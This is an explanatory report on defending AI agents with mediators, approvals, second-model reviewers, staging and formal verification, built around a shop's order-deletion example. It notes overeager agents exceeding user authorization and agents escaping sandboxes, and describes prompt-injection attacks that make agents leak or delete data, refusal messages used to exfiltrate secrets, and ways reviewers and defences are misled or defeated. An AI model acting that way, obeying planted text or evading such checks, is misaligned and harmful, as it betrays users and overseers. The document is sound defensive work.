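A simple list of tools can work surprisingly well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results for GPT-4o and found that the tool filter cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 6.5%. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 67.1% to 69.7%, which could be chance. In Li and colleagues' test, the same kind of filter lowered Qwen3-max's task completion by 18 percentage points, so the effect on ordinary tasks depends heavily on the model and set-up.

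Progent's results vary in the same way. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a rival system, found that Progent kept successful attacks low in one setting but completed only 5.8% of tasks under attack. In another, Progent kept successful attacks in single figures without completing fewer ordinary tasks. In one set of tests, Kairos itself reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and raised the tasks completed under attack from 59.8% to 69.5%. Each of these systems looks best in its own designers' tests, so the comparisons need to be repeated independently.

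A low attack success rate means little without the number of tasks completed. In an AgentDojo test in *CT0* (2026), a guard that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the guard.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are also becoming too easy for newer models to resist. *GRAD* (2026) ran 70 attacks on DeepSeek Flash without any defence, and only one succeeded. A defence can hardly improve on that, and the result doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker who adapts to it. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

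*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this dependence on the model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker had full control of the agent. Of the attacks that its defence failed to stop, 14 (78%) used the same type of action as the user's task. Ticket 881 is an attack of this kind. Another extension, AgentDojo-MQ from *SPA* (2026), covers a series of requests in which an agent reuses earlier results, so text planted during one request can cause damage in a later one.

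### What can be proved

Tests can show only that known attacks fail, while a proof can cover every attack if someone first defines what counts as a security failure. Dongol rejects the obvious definition, that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, because it is too strict. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell strangers when its user is free.

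Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same mediator, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs with the same attacker messages but different user secrets, where the attacker can see a difference between the runs. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart through it, an attacker could also tell them apart through the reference agent, perhaps with different messages.

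Suppose an attacker's email tells the assistant to send its user's calendar. Sending it isn't a leak under this definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar with an ordinary meeting request. Also sending a password reset code would be a leak, because no message would make the reference agent send one.

The main result is a fence theorem. An agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the mediator permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted material. In one of Dongol's examples, the withdrawal comes too late. The agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret while it still has its tool for sending messages, so planted text in the email can make it send the secret. An agent that handles one email after another can get its tools back only in a fresh session that retains nothing from the earlier email.

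The proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the theory and 25 example agents. But the theorem covers a simplified agent with several important conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so agents that choose each call as they go are excluded.
- Each injection causes only one call, and the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets or on the mediator's answers.
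- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their exact timing or any refusals.

A mediator that refuses everything also satisfies the definition, so the proof gives no assurance that the agent can do its job.

The shop can apply the theorem to ticket 880. If it gives the agent a fixed plan and the mediator withdraws `export_orders` before the agent reads its first ticket, no ticket can make the agent leak the orders through that tool. Withdrawing the tool doesn't affect the clean-up, which doesn't need it.

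The theorem doesn't cover ticket 881, because deleting the wrong orders reveals nothing to the attacker. Progent's guarantee can cover it. If the first policy fixes `years` at 7, no ticket can widen the policy to include 1 without approval. The guarantee proves that the mediator will enforce the limit, but not that the drafting model set the right limit.

### What a refusal gives away

Conseca, Progent and ToolFence all report refused calls to the agent so that it can correct a mistake or try another way. But a refusal also reveals information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of planted instructions for an agent to read a protected password file.

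1. The mediator refuses and gives "permission denied" as the reason.
2. The agent can now infer that the file exists, since the reason would otherwise have been "file not found".
3. The planted text tells the agent to email that fact to the attacker.
4. The email contains nothing from the file, so a system that labels only data returned by tools lets it through.

One refusal reveals little, but an attacker can have the agent try hundreds of names and collect the answers. Chinaei's system, ARM, therefore records each refusal in the same graph it uses to trace data. It treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by the refusal, and can block that call if it would send something out. This is a rough rule, because the next call may be unrelated to the refusal and the influence may appear only in a later call. ARM blocked all three attack scenarios Chinaei tested, which simple taint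 tracking missed. Three scenarios aren't enough to show how often ARM would block legitimate work.

Dongol finds the same weakness in a model of CaMeL's labels. The agent was secure as long as refused requests stayed hidden, but it leaked information if the attacker could see their contents. Dongol recommends that refusals not reveal the arguments of the refused call.

The shop's mediator leaks similar information. It reports which deletions it refused because of open disputes, so anyone who can get the agent to try deleting order 4471 and pass on the result can learn whether that customer is in dispute with the shop. The mediator could withhold the reason, but then the agent couldn't tell the owner why 31 orders were left behind.

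It is better to limit where the answer can go. The clean-up agent has no tool for replying to tickets, and the mediator has withdrawn `export_orders`, so the agent can report refusals only to the owner. If the shop later lets the agent answer customers, the shop should start a new session with none of the clean-up's refusals in context.

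## Holding back requests that are permitted but may do harm

A request can follow every rule and still be wrong. Suppose the shop takes over a smaller rival and copies the rival's orders into its own table. The owner asks the agent to archive and delete the 12,400 imported orders that are more than seven years old. For imported orders, `placed_on` holds the date of the import, so the mediator can't use it to check their age, and the programmer lets the agent select them by order number instead. The mediator still requires each order to have an exact archived copy and no open dispute.

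The rival's system stored each order's date as the number of days since 1 January 2000. The agent misreads this number as the order's age in days, so it selects the 12,400 orders with the highest numbers, which are the newest. It archives them and asks to delete them.

The mediator would allow the request because the order numbers are valid, the agent holds a capability for deleting up to 12,400 imported orders, every order matches its copy, and none is in dispute. Checking provenance doesn't help, because the agent took the dates from the shop's own table without outside influence. A correct request would differ only in its order numbers. The programmer could add a rule about the date column, but would first have to work out what the column's numbers mean, which the agent got wrong.

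The archive would preserve the data, but the warehouse packs parcels from the orders table, so some customers would wait for parcels that nobody was going to send. The shop also emails customers when it closes their orders, and it can't take those emails back.

### Asking a person to approve

The mediator could ask the owner, "Allow the agent to delete 12,400 imported orders?" The owner requested exactly that and would probably say yes. A useful prompt has to describe the effect, and the mediator has to write it from its own queries, because a description from the agent would repeat the agent's mistake. For this request, the prompt should show:

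- how many orders the agent wants to delete and what they are worth
- facts that the agent didn't use to choose them, such as that 310 are awaiting delivery
- a few complete orders that the mediator has picked at random
- whether the shop can undo the deletion, and for how long

The 310 undelivered orders would alert the owner even if the owner knew nothing about the date column.

The approval should cover only what the shop's owner saw, in this case one exact list of order numbers. In Zhang's Agent libOS, the runtime prepares the preview in a standard form. An approval can authorize a single use, and the runtime is designed to check again, just before it acts, for anything that may have changed. NVIDIA likewise recommends a new approval each time an agent tries to cross an isolation boundary, and considers a single approval for all later attempts inadequate. But not all products follow this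 advice. OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

#### How often people refuse

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

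In a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when this prompt came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

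This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts when they see many of them. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the shop's owner would. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost anything.

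#### One prompt or 25

If the agent deletes the orders in batches of 500, the mediator can ask the owner to approve each of the 25 batches separately or the whole list at once.

Asking 25 times gives the owner more chances to notice the mistake, but an owner who misses it in the first prompt will probably miss it in the others, because the prompts all look alike and contain the same mistake. The chance of at least one refusal is therefore probably lower than the 97% it would be if the owner had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each batch. A refusal may also come too late. Even with independent chances, there is a 48% chance that the owner approves the first five batches, which contain 2,500 orders.

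Some evidence suggests that people look more closely at a summary than at individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, rather than because the plans are dangerous, so the difference doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes.

A summary can also hide a few bad items. One undelivered order among 12,399 old ones would hardly change the totals, so the mediator should list unusual orders separately. With those orders listed, the shop should use a single prompt for the whole list before the first deletion.

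### Asking a second model to review

A second model can review every request without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's stated reasons, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which are the usual source of planted instructions.

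The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In the second, it reasons at length about only the actions it flagged in the first, so it can clear a flagged action but can't catch one that the first stage let through. Adding the second stage greatly reduces false alarms but increases the number of harmful actions missed.

| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
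|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 in real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Because there were only 52 cases, the reviewer's true miss rate for these actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

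Codex has a similar reviewer that decides whether an action may leave the agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused seven, and Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In separate tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions.

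The developers ran these tests on their own products, and both warn against relying on the reviewers alone. Testers at OpenAI misled its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to give firm guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an independent test, describes a far higher miss rate on 128 deliberately ambiguous administration tasks.

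Claude Code's reviewer doesn't check edits to files in the project folder, and Codex's doesn't check actions the sandbox already allows. The shop's mediator would have to send all important deletions for review, even though its rules allow them.

#### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A reviewer like Anthropic's wouldn't catch the wrong deletion. It would receive the owner's request to delete 12,400 imported orders and a matching call, but not the dates, because they came from a tool result.

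The mediator could show it the date column, but it might misread the numbers just as the agent did. This is more likely if both are the same model or were trained on similar data. A model from another company may help, but any model could mistake an unexplained column of numbers for ages.

Giving the reviewer different evidence is safer. If the mediator supplies each order's delivery status, the reviewer can flag that 310 of these supposedly old orders haven't arrived yet. A fixed rule could also flag undelivered orders, and would be more reliable once someone had thought of it, but a second model may detect a contradiction that nobody wrote a rule for.

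### Staging and undoing

The shop can also stage a request by carrying it out on a copy or leaving it pending, so that someone can inspect the result before it takes effect.

#### Files and running programs

The simplest method is to copy the agent's files before a risky command and restore them if something goes wrong. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested this on a 250 MB project. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mainly because of the copying. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the increase between those times is about 39%.

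Yan's system restored the files in all 20 tests in which a command failed. But it restores files only if the command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong files without an error, the system treats it as a success and discards its copy of the files.

Copy-on-write greatly reduces the copying that staging requires. The original and the copy share all their data at first, and the system duplicates a piece only when something changes it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this for agents that try several approaches and often need to go back to an earlier point. To save the files, DeltaBox makes the current layer of changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top. To go back, it switches to the earlier set of layers.

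DeltaBox also saves running programs, because if it restored only the files, a program's memory could still refer to files that no longer existed. It keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts a new process from that copy when needed. Saving takes 10.83 ms and happens while the agent waits for the model. Restoring takes an average of 1.86 ms. In tests on software problems, saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of the total time, compared with 39 to 51% for earlier methods.

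#### Transactions in the operating system

Restoring a saved copy of a whole system also erases anything other people have changed since the save. A transaction avoids this by keeping one program's changes separate until they are complete. Databases have long offered transactions, and *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) added them to Linux in a system called TxOS.

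1. A program makes a system call to begin a transaction.
2. When it changes something, such as a file, TxOS gives it a private copy. Other programs continue to see the original.
3. If another program needs the same object in a way that conflicts, TxOS makes one of them wait or start again.
4. When the program ends the transaction, TxOS puts all its changes into effect together. If the program cancels, TxOS discards them.

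For example, Porter and colleagues installed software in a transaction. When a faulty package failed to install, TxOS undid the installation without affecting other programs' work. Installing OpenSSH, a remote-login program, took 10% longer than on ordinary Linux. Most other tests took between one and two times as long, and some that wrote many files were faster because TxOS grouped the writes. The prototype supported 150 of Linux's 303 system calls, but not those for networking.

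#### Staging an agent's whole task

An agent's task may combine file changes with messages to other systems. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds both back until it has checked them. It makes file changes on a separate copy, puts messages and other external actions in an outbox, and records which earlier results each change or message depends on. When the task is ready, it checks everything together. If the checks pass, it applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

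Cordon runs a command on a copy of the files so it can check what the command actually did. In one test, a clean-up command stayed within the folder it was allowed to use but deleted more files than the policy permitted. Cordon checked the full list of deletions on the copy and discarded those changes.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that would end in harm. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of harm that Cordon's rules address, so this result mainly shows that the system works as designed. Cordon also undid failed steps correctly in all 15 trials, with a median time of 4.17 ms. Undoing them with ordinary use of Git, a code-management tool, typically left 73 differences behind.

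Cordon accounted for 22 to 23% of the running time, not counting waits for approval. With those waits included and every request approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

A limit on the number of deletions wouldn't help the shop, because the correct clean-up also removes 12,400 orders. Staging only gives someone a chance to catch the mistake. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly requires a task to meet its conditions and invariants before its effects become final, but someone still has to choose conditions that the wrong deletion would fail.

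The shop can stage its deletion without special software. The mediator saves the 12,400 order numbers as a pending list, leaves the orders in the table, and holds back the emails. A database transaction left open overnight would interfere with other work, so the mediator starts one only after the owner approves. It then repeats its checks, deletes the orders, and sends the emails only once the deletions have succeeded.

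#### Making up for what has already happened

Some actions take effect before anyone can discover a problem. The system may then be able to compensate by taking a second action that makes up for the first. In Yan's example, an agent starts a rented cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's files doesn't stop the server, so the system has to ask the cloud provider to shut it down.

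The compensation should be ready before the agent acts, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires the policy for each action with outside effects to include its compensation. It also warns that compensation gets harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's action may interfere with another's.

The shop can compensate for the wrong deletion by copying the orders back from the archive. But a customer may have noticed a missing order and placed it again, and restoring the first order would then send two parcels. The shop has to check for such changes before it restores anything.

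Few agent systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to undo actions. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system.

#### What can't be staged or undone

An email can be held in an outbox, but it can't be recalled once sent. A second email can correct it, though the recipient may already have acted on the first. *Parallax* (2026) saves the current state before any destructive action, but it can't guarantee to reverse effects on outside systems either.

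Disclosing a secret is worse because the shop may be unable to undo it. The shop can change a password that an agent reveals, but it can't make a customer's home address private again.

A message also can't wait in an outbox if its sender needs a reply before continuing. If a program sends a message inside a TxOS transaction and waits for the reply, it waits forever, because TxOS holds the message until the transaction ends. Porter and colleagues had to change the OpenSSH package because its installation script sent the running server a command to stop and then waited for it to do so. An agent has the same problem when it looks something up on an outside website. Its request has to go out before it can get an answer, and the request itself may contain a secret.

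### Sorting requests by harm and reversibility

To keep prompts rare, the mediator should sort requests by how much harm they could do and whether the shop can undo them. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar criteria for coding agents. OpenAI's reviewer can approve low-risk actions, but should approve high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorized them. Anthropic graded past sessions on a harm scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

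| Can the shop undo it? | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, completely | Run it and log it: edit a file in the microVM | Stage it and have a second model review it: change every price in an unpublished catalogue |
| Partly, or at some cost | Have a second model review it: refund $20 | Stage it and have a person approve the whole job: delete 12,400 orders |
| No | Have a second model review it and delay it briefly: email one customer | Leave it to a person: send the customer list outside the shop |

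The mediator should sort requests based on their type and current effect, without relying on the agent's opinion. It should treat an action as irreversible unless someone has tested a way to undo it. Like the limits on totals, the measure of harm has to cover the whole job.

### How many harmful requests get through

Suppose the agents in a large business make 100,000 requests a year and 1,000 of them are harmful. Tests have shown that the rules stop 80% of harmful requests, a second model stops 80%, and staging stops 60% because staff notice the problem before the effect becomes final. If the layers fail independently, the number that get through is:

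> 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 16

But the layers may tend to miss the same requests. Suppose 800 of the harmful requests are obvious mistakes and 200 are plausible ones, like the request to delete the newest orders. The rules and the second model each stop 95% of the obvious mistakes, and staging stops 70%. Each layer stops only 20% of the plausible ones. Across all 1,000 requests, the layers still stop 80%, 80% and 60%, so testing each layer alone would give the same results as before, even though together they let through far more harmful requests.

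| Harmful requests remaining | Layers fail independently | Obvious mistakes | Plausible mistakes | Layers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| After the rules | 200 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| After the second model | 40 | 2 | 128 | 130 |
| After staging | 16 | Under 1 | 102 | About 103 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. More than six times as many harmful requests get through as in the independent case, and almost all of them are plausible mistakes.

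These figures are invented, but Anthropic's study of paid testers found the same pattern. Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the dangerous commands, and the reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053. If people and the reviewer had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught 6. Adding a person after the reviewer would therefore have helped less than their separate catch rates suggest.

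In the invented example, catching every obvious mistake would prevent fewer than one more harmful request a year. If staff reviewing staged requests caught half of the plausible mistakes instead of a fifth, the number getting through would fall from 103 to about 65. The shop should therefore add checks that use evidence the agent did not. Asking the warehouse whether any of the 12,400 orders are still waiting to ship would help more than asking another model to read the same date column.

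## Testing whether the arrangement holds

The estimate that 103 harmful requests would get through relied on invented catch rates, which the shop has to replace with measurements. It also relied on the assumptions that every request passes through the layers and that the agent can't edit the rules.

Each of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor can be tested. The shop should run the tests on a copy of its system with made-up customers, at first without a model. A tester takes administrator rights inside the agent's microVM and sends requests directly. This resembles Airlock's threat model, in which the agent has full control of its own machine. If the tester had to get a model to send forbidden requests, the system might pass only because the model never sent them.

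### Looking for a way around the mediator

To find routes that avoid the mediator, the tester has to start from the orders table and list everything that can change it, including database accounts, automatic deletions, the website, backup jobs and staff tools. Sending bad requests to the mediator can't reveal these routes. For each item on the list, the tester checks whether the agent can use or trigger it, directly or through another program. The tester also tries to connect from the microVM to the database and everything else on the shop's network. Only connections to the mediator and the proxy for the model should succeed.

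The last step comes after a practice run of the clean-up, when the tester compares the database's own record of every deleted row with the mediator's log.

- **Pass:** The database recorded 12,369 deletions, and each one matches a request that the mediator permitted.
- **Fail:** The database recorded 12,372 deletions. The agent also used a tool for closing customer accounts, and the database automatically deleted three orders along with the accounts.

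The second result is a failure even if all three orders were old and archived, because nothing checked them. It is the same kind of fault as XSA-148 in Xen. The tester should also delete one order by hand to confirm that the comparison detects the deletion.

### Trying to change the mediator

The tester next tries to alter the mediator's code, its capability table, the `deletable_orders` view and the log, first from inside the microVM and then from the host, which the agent would control if it broke out.

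The tester should also send malformed requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, so any interface the model can reach must withstand deliberate misuse.

Software updates may also provide an indirect route. Suppose the shop has a coding agent that can change the mediator's source code, and an automatic job installs every change. The coding agent then controls the rules, even though it can't connect to the mediator. The tester has to find out which people and programs can release a new version.

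- **Pass:** The code, the view and the limits in each capability are the same as before. Every earlier log entry is intact, and the log has a new entry for each request the tester sent to the mediator.
- **Fail:** The agent can't edit the log, but the log's disk fills up and the mediator continues to delete orders without recording them. It should refuse to make changes it can't log.

### Examining the mediator

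To test whether the rules are definite, the shop can give the written rules and a set of requests to someone who didn't build the mediator, and ask that person to predict each result. A wrong prediction means the code is wrong or the rules are unclear. A rule that depends on a language model's judgement fails this test, because nobody can predict the model's answer to every input.

The shop's deletion rule is simple enough to test completely for a single order at rest. The order is either old enough or not, its archived copy is exact, different or missing, and it either has an open dispute or doesn't. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the mediator should delete the order in only one of them.

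- **Pass:** The mediator deletes one of the 12 test orders. When the tester removes any one condition from the view, such as the one about disputes, at least one test fails.
- **Fail:** The tester removes the condition about disputes and every test still succeeds, so the tests never checked that condition.

Testing twelve orders can't cover a dispute that a customer opens during a deletion, or every long sequence of requests. There are too many sequences to test one by one, but a proof can cover them all.

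### What seL4's proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program matches a precise specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the functional correctness of seL4, a small capability-based kernel, meaning that its C code does only what its specification allows.

The proof uses three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each system call, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. The proof connects the C code to the executable specification, and the executable specification to the abstract one.

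1. Define when a state of the more detailed description corresponds to a state of the simpler one.
2. Take any step that the detailed description allows from such a state.
3. Prove that the simpler description allows a step that leaves the two states in correspondence again.

If this is true of every step, no sequence of steps can make the C code do something the specification rules out. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as the rule that a reference the kernel may use always points to an object of the right type.

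The proof makes no assumptions about what user programs do, so it covers benign, buggy and malicious ones. It also shows that the kernel checks every argument correctly. The proof therefore holds for the kernel's own behaviour whether an agent is mistaken, hijacked or hostile.

#### What it took

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Design and programming took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20 person-years. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went largely into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The complete proof, including its libraries, has 200,000 lines.

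Ordinary use and an early port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in seL4's C code. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple mistakes such as typos. By its own count, the seL4 project has found no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, over more than 15 years of testing and use. It has found defects over the same period in parts of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover.

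#### What it assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

- The hardware might not behave as the proof expects.
- The proof takes the kernel's assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code as correct.
- A device that writes directly to memory might overwrite the kernel.
- Programs might leak secrets through timing, which the separate proof of confidentiality doesn't cover.

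The 2009 proof also assumed a correct compiler. On some processors, a later tool removes that assumption by checking the compiled code.

The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't guarantee the specification describes what users expect. If the shop's specification gave a retention period of one year instead of seven, a verified mediator would delete six years of orders that the owner wanted to keep.

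Each proof also applies only to certain configurations. For x86-64 processors, which are common in servers, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness but not the security proofs, and excludes hypervisor mode. If the shop used seL4 to run its microVMs on such a server, it would be relying on unverified code.

#### How other software compares

The first test version of Linux 7.2 has about 32 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, according to OSTechNix, or about 3,700 times as many as seL4. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since more than half of Linux is drivers, according to Leemhuis in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, and one machine needs only a few of them. But even 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years to verify at seL4's rate. The real figure would probably be higher, since each invariant has to remain true during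 everything else the kernel does.

Agent runtimes are smaller than Linux but much larger than seL4. In February 2026, one researcher counted about 330,000 lines in the popular open-source runtime OpenClaw, plus 1,156 outside packages (Avidani, 2026, *OpenClaw*).

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that every part of a local agent's runtime has the same rights on the user's machine as the whole agent. No internal boundary stops a fault from spreading, so all of the code needs examining. The researchers collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code and used 217 of them to test two automatic code scanners. With standard rules, the scanners detected 14% and 22% of the flaws. Rules written for agent software raised this to 75% and 67%, but on current code they also produced many doubtful warnings that people had to sort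 through. Scanning is useful, but it misses too many flaws for a large runtime to be a good mediator.

The shop would probably gain more from the 12 test orders and the comparison of records than from proving its decision code correct. That code might be only a few hundred lines, which is small enough to verify, but it runs on Linux and relies on PostgreSQL to apply the view, so a proof would still assume that those two very large programs work.

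### How deployed agents fail

Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven real attacks on deployed agents, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Devin and Cursor, and linked each attack to one or more security principles it violated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* updates the analysis.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data goes only where the policy allows | 11 |
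| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 |

The products often had some protection, but it was incomplete. For example, Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but exempted one such command.

All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, which isn't one of Anderson's three conditions, so the shop needs a separate test for it. The shop can add a made-up customer with a unique address to the test database and look for that address in everything that leaves the system. This would catch simple leaks, but not an address the agent had encoded or paraphrased.

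The counts are only a rough guide. The researchers chose attacks they considered representative, so the table doesn't show how common each failure is. The classification also involves judgement. For example, the 2026 paper's discussion of an attack on ChatGPT's memory includes a violation of least privilege that its table leaves out. The researchers argue that the principles could have prevented these attacks, but they didn't test this by rebuilding the products.

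#### Four runtimes treated as operating systems

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the runtime to a kernel. An operating system checks file access at a higher privilege level than the programs requesting it. All four runtimes examined in the paper lack this protection, because the code that checks file access runs at the same level as the code that handles untrusted input. The runtimes also put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, whereas an operating system gives each process its own memory.

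Pirch and colleagues tested 16 attacks on each runtime. They installed the runtime in a virtual machine and restored a clean snapshot before every test. A monitor in the machine's kernel watched for the forbidden effect, such as a write to a protected file, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it produced that effect at least once in three tries. The table leaves out attacks that didn't apply to a runtime, for instance because it lacked the feature under attack.

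| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Log and security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
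| **Attacks that succeeded** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default. The other three runtimes do, or had one switched on for the test, and they blocked 13 of the 15 sandbox attacks. But none of the four stopped one user from getting another's data or the agent from sending unauthorized messages. Attackers could tamper with the log on every runtime except Nanobot.

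Almost half of the applicable attacks on Nanobot worked, even though its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines. A small program is easier to examine, but it can still lack a necessary check.

Most of these results come from one model, although repeating the IronClaw tests with two other models largely confirmed them. The researchers mostly used the recommended default settings, tried only direct attacks, and didn't measure how well the runtimes did useful work. IronClaw's count is low partly because it has fewer features to attack, so the table doesn't show that it is the best choice for a given job.

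### Trusting every service the agent can reach

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites OpenAI's own report that agents under test in 2026 got past their sandboxes and reached outside systems. The paper argues that such failures show containment has to cover the whole boundary, not that containment is impossible. It concedes that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

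Every service the agent can reach belongs to the trusted computing base. A service usually has rights that the agent lacks, such as access to the internet or to other people's data, and an agent that can trick the service or take it over can use those rights. The only exception is a service so confined that controlling it would give the agent nothing new.

The shop can go through its services one at a time and ask what the agent could do with full control of each.

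- **The proxy for the model:** It holds the model key and connects to the internet, so the agent could send customer data anywhere. A firewall on another machine should let the proxy connect only to the model's provider.
- **The ticket system:** It can email every customer. The agent only needs to read tickets, so the shop can give it a copy of them and remove its access to the live system.
- **The mediator:** It can delete any order that the view contains. The shop can't avoid trusting it, which is why it has to be small.

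The shop should repeat this exercise whenever someone connects a new service, even one that seems to have nothing to do with the orders.

### What to measure

Attack figures alone don't show whether the arrangement is any good, so the shop needs five measures.

| Measure | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Forbidden outcomes that a tester achieves while adapting to the defence, within a stated time | Averaging over a fixed list of attacks |
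| Legitimate requests refused | The share of requests the owner would want that the mediator refuses | Counting the 31 disputed orders as wrongful refusals |
| Tasks completed | Whole jobs that the agent finishes correctly, with and without the mediator | Counting permitted requests instead of finished jobs |
| Delay | The time for a typical job and for the slowest 5%, including waits for approval | Reporting only how long the check takes |
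| Completeness of the log | The share of changes in the database's own record that match a log entry | Comparing only the totals |

The log should be complete, because the few missing entries may be the ones that matter. A log that accounts for 12,360 of 12,369 deletions is 99.9% complete, but nobody can tell who requested the other nine.

#### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

A static test set is a fixed list of attacks, often older than the defence being tested. Designers can adjust the defence until those attacks fail, and developers may have trained the model to resist them. Some newer models resist nearly all of AgentDojo's standard attacks without any added defence. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks developed separately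 against a model and its guard could be combined to get past both.

The average success rate is also misleading. Suppose 2 of 100 fixed attacks succeed, and the shop reports a rate of 2%. An attacker who discovers one of those two can use it every time, and if it works reliably, the success rate against the shop is close to 100%.

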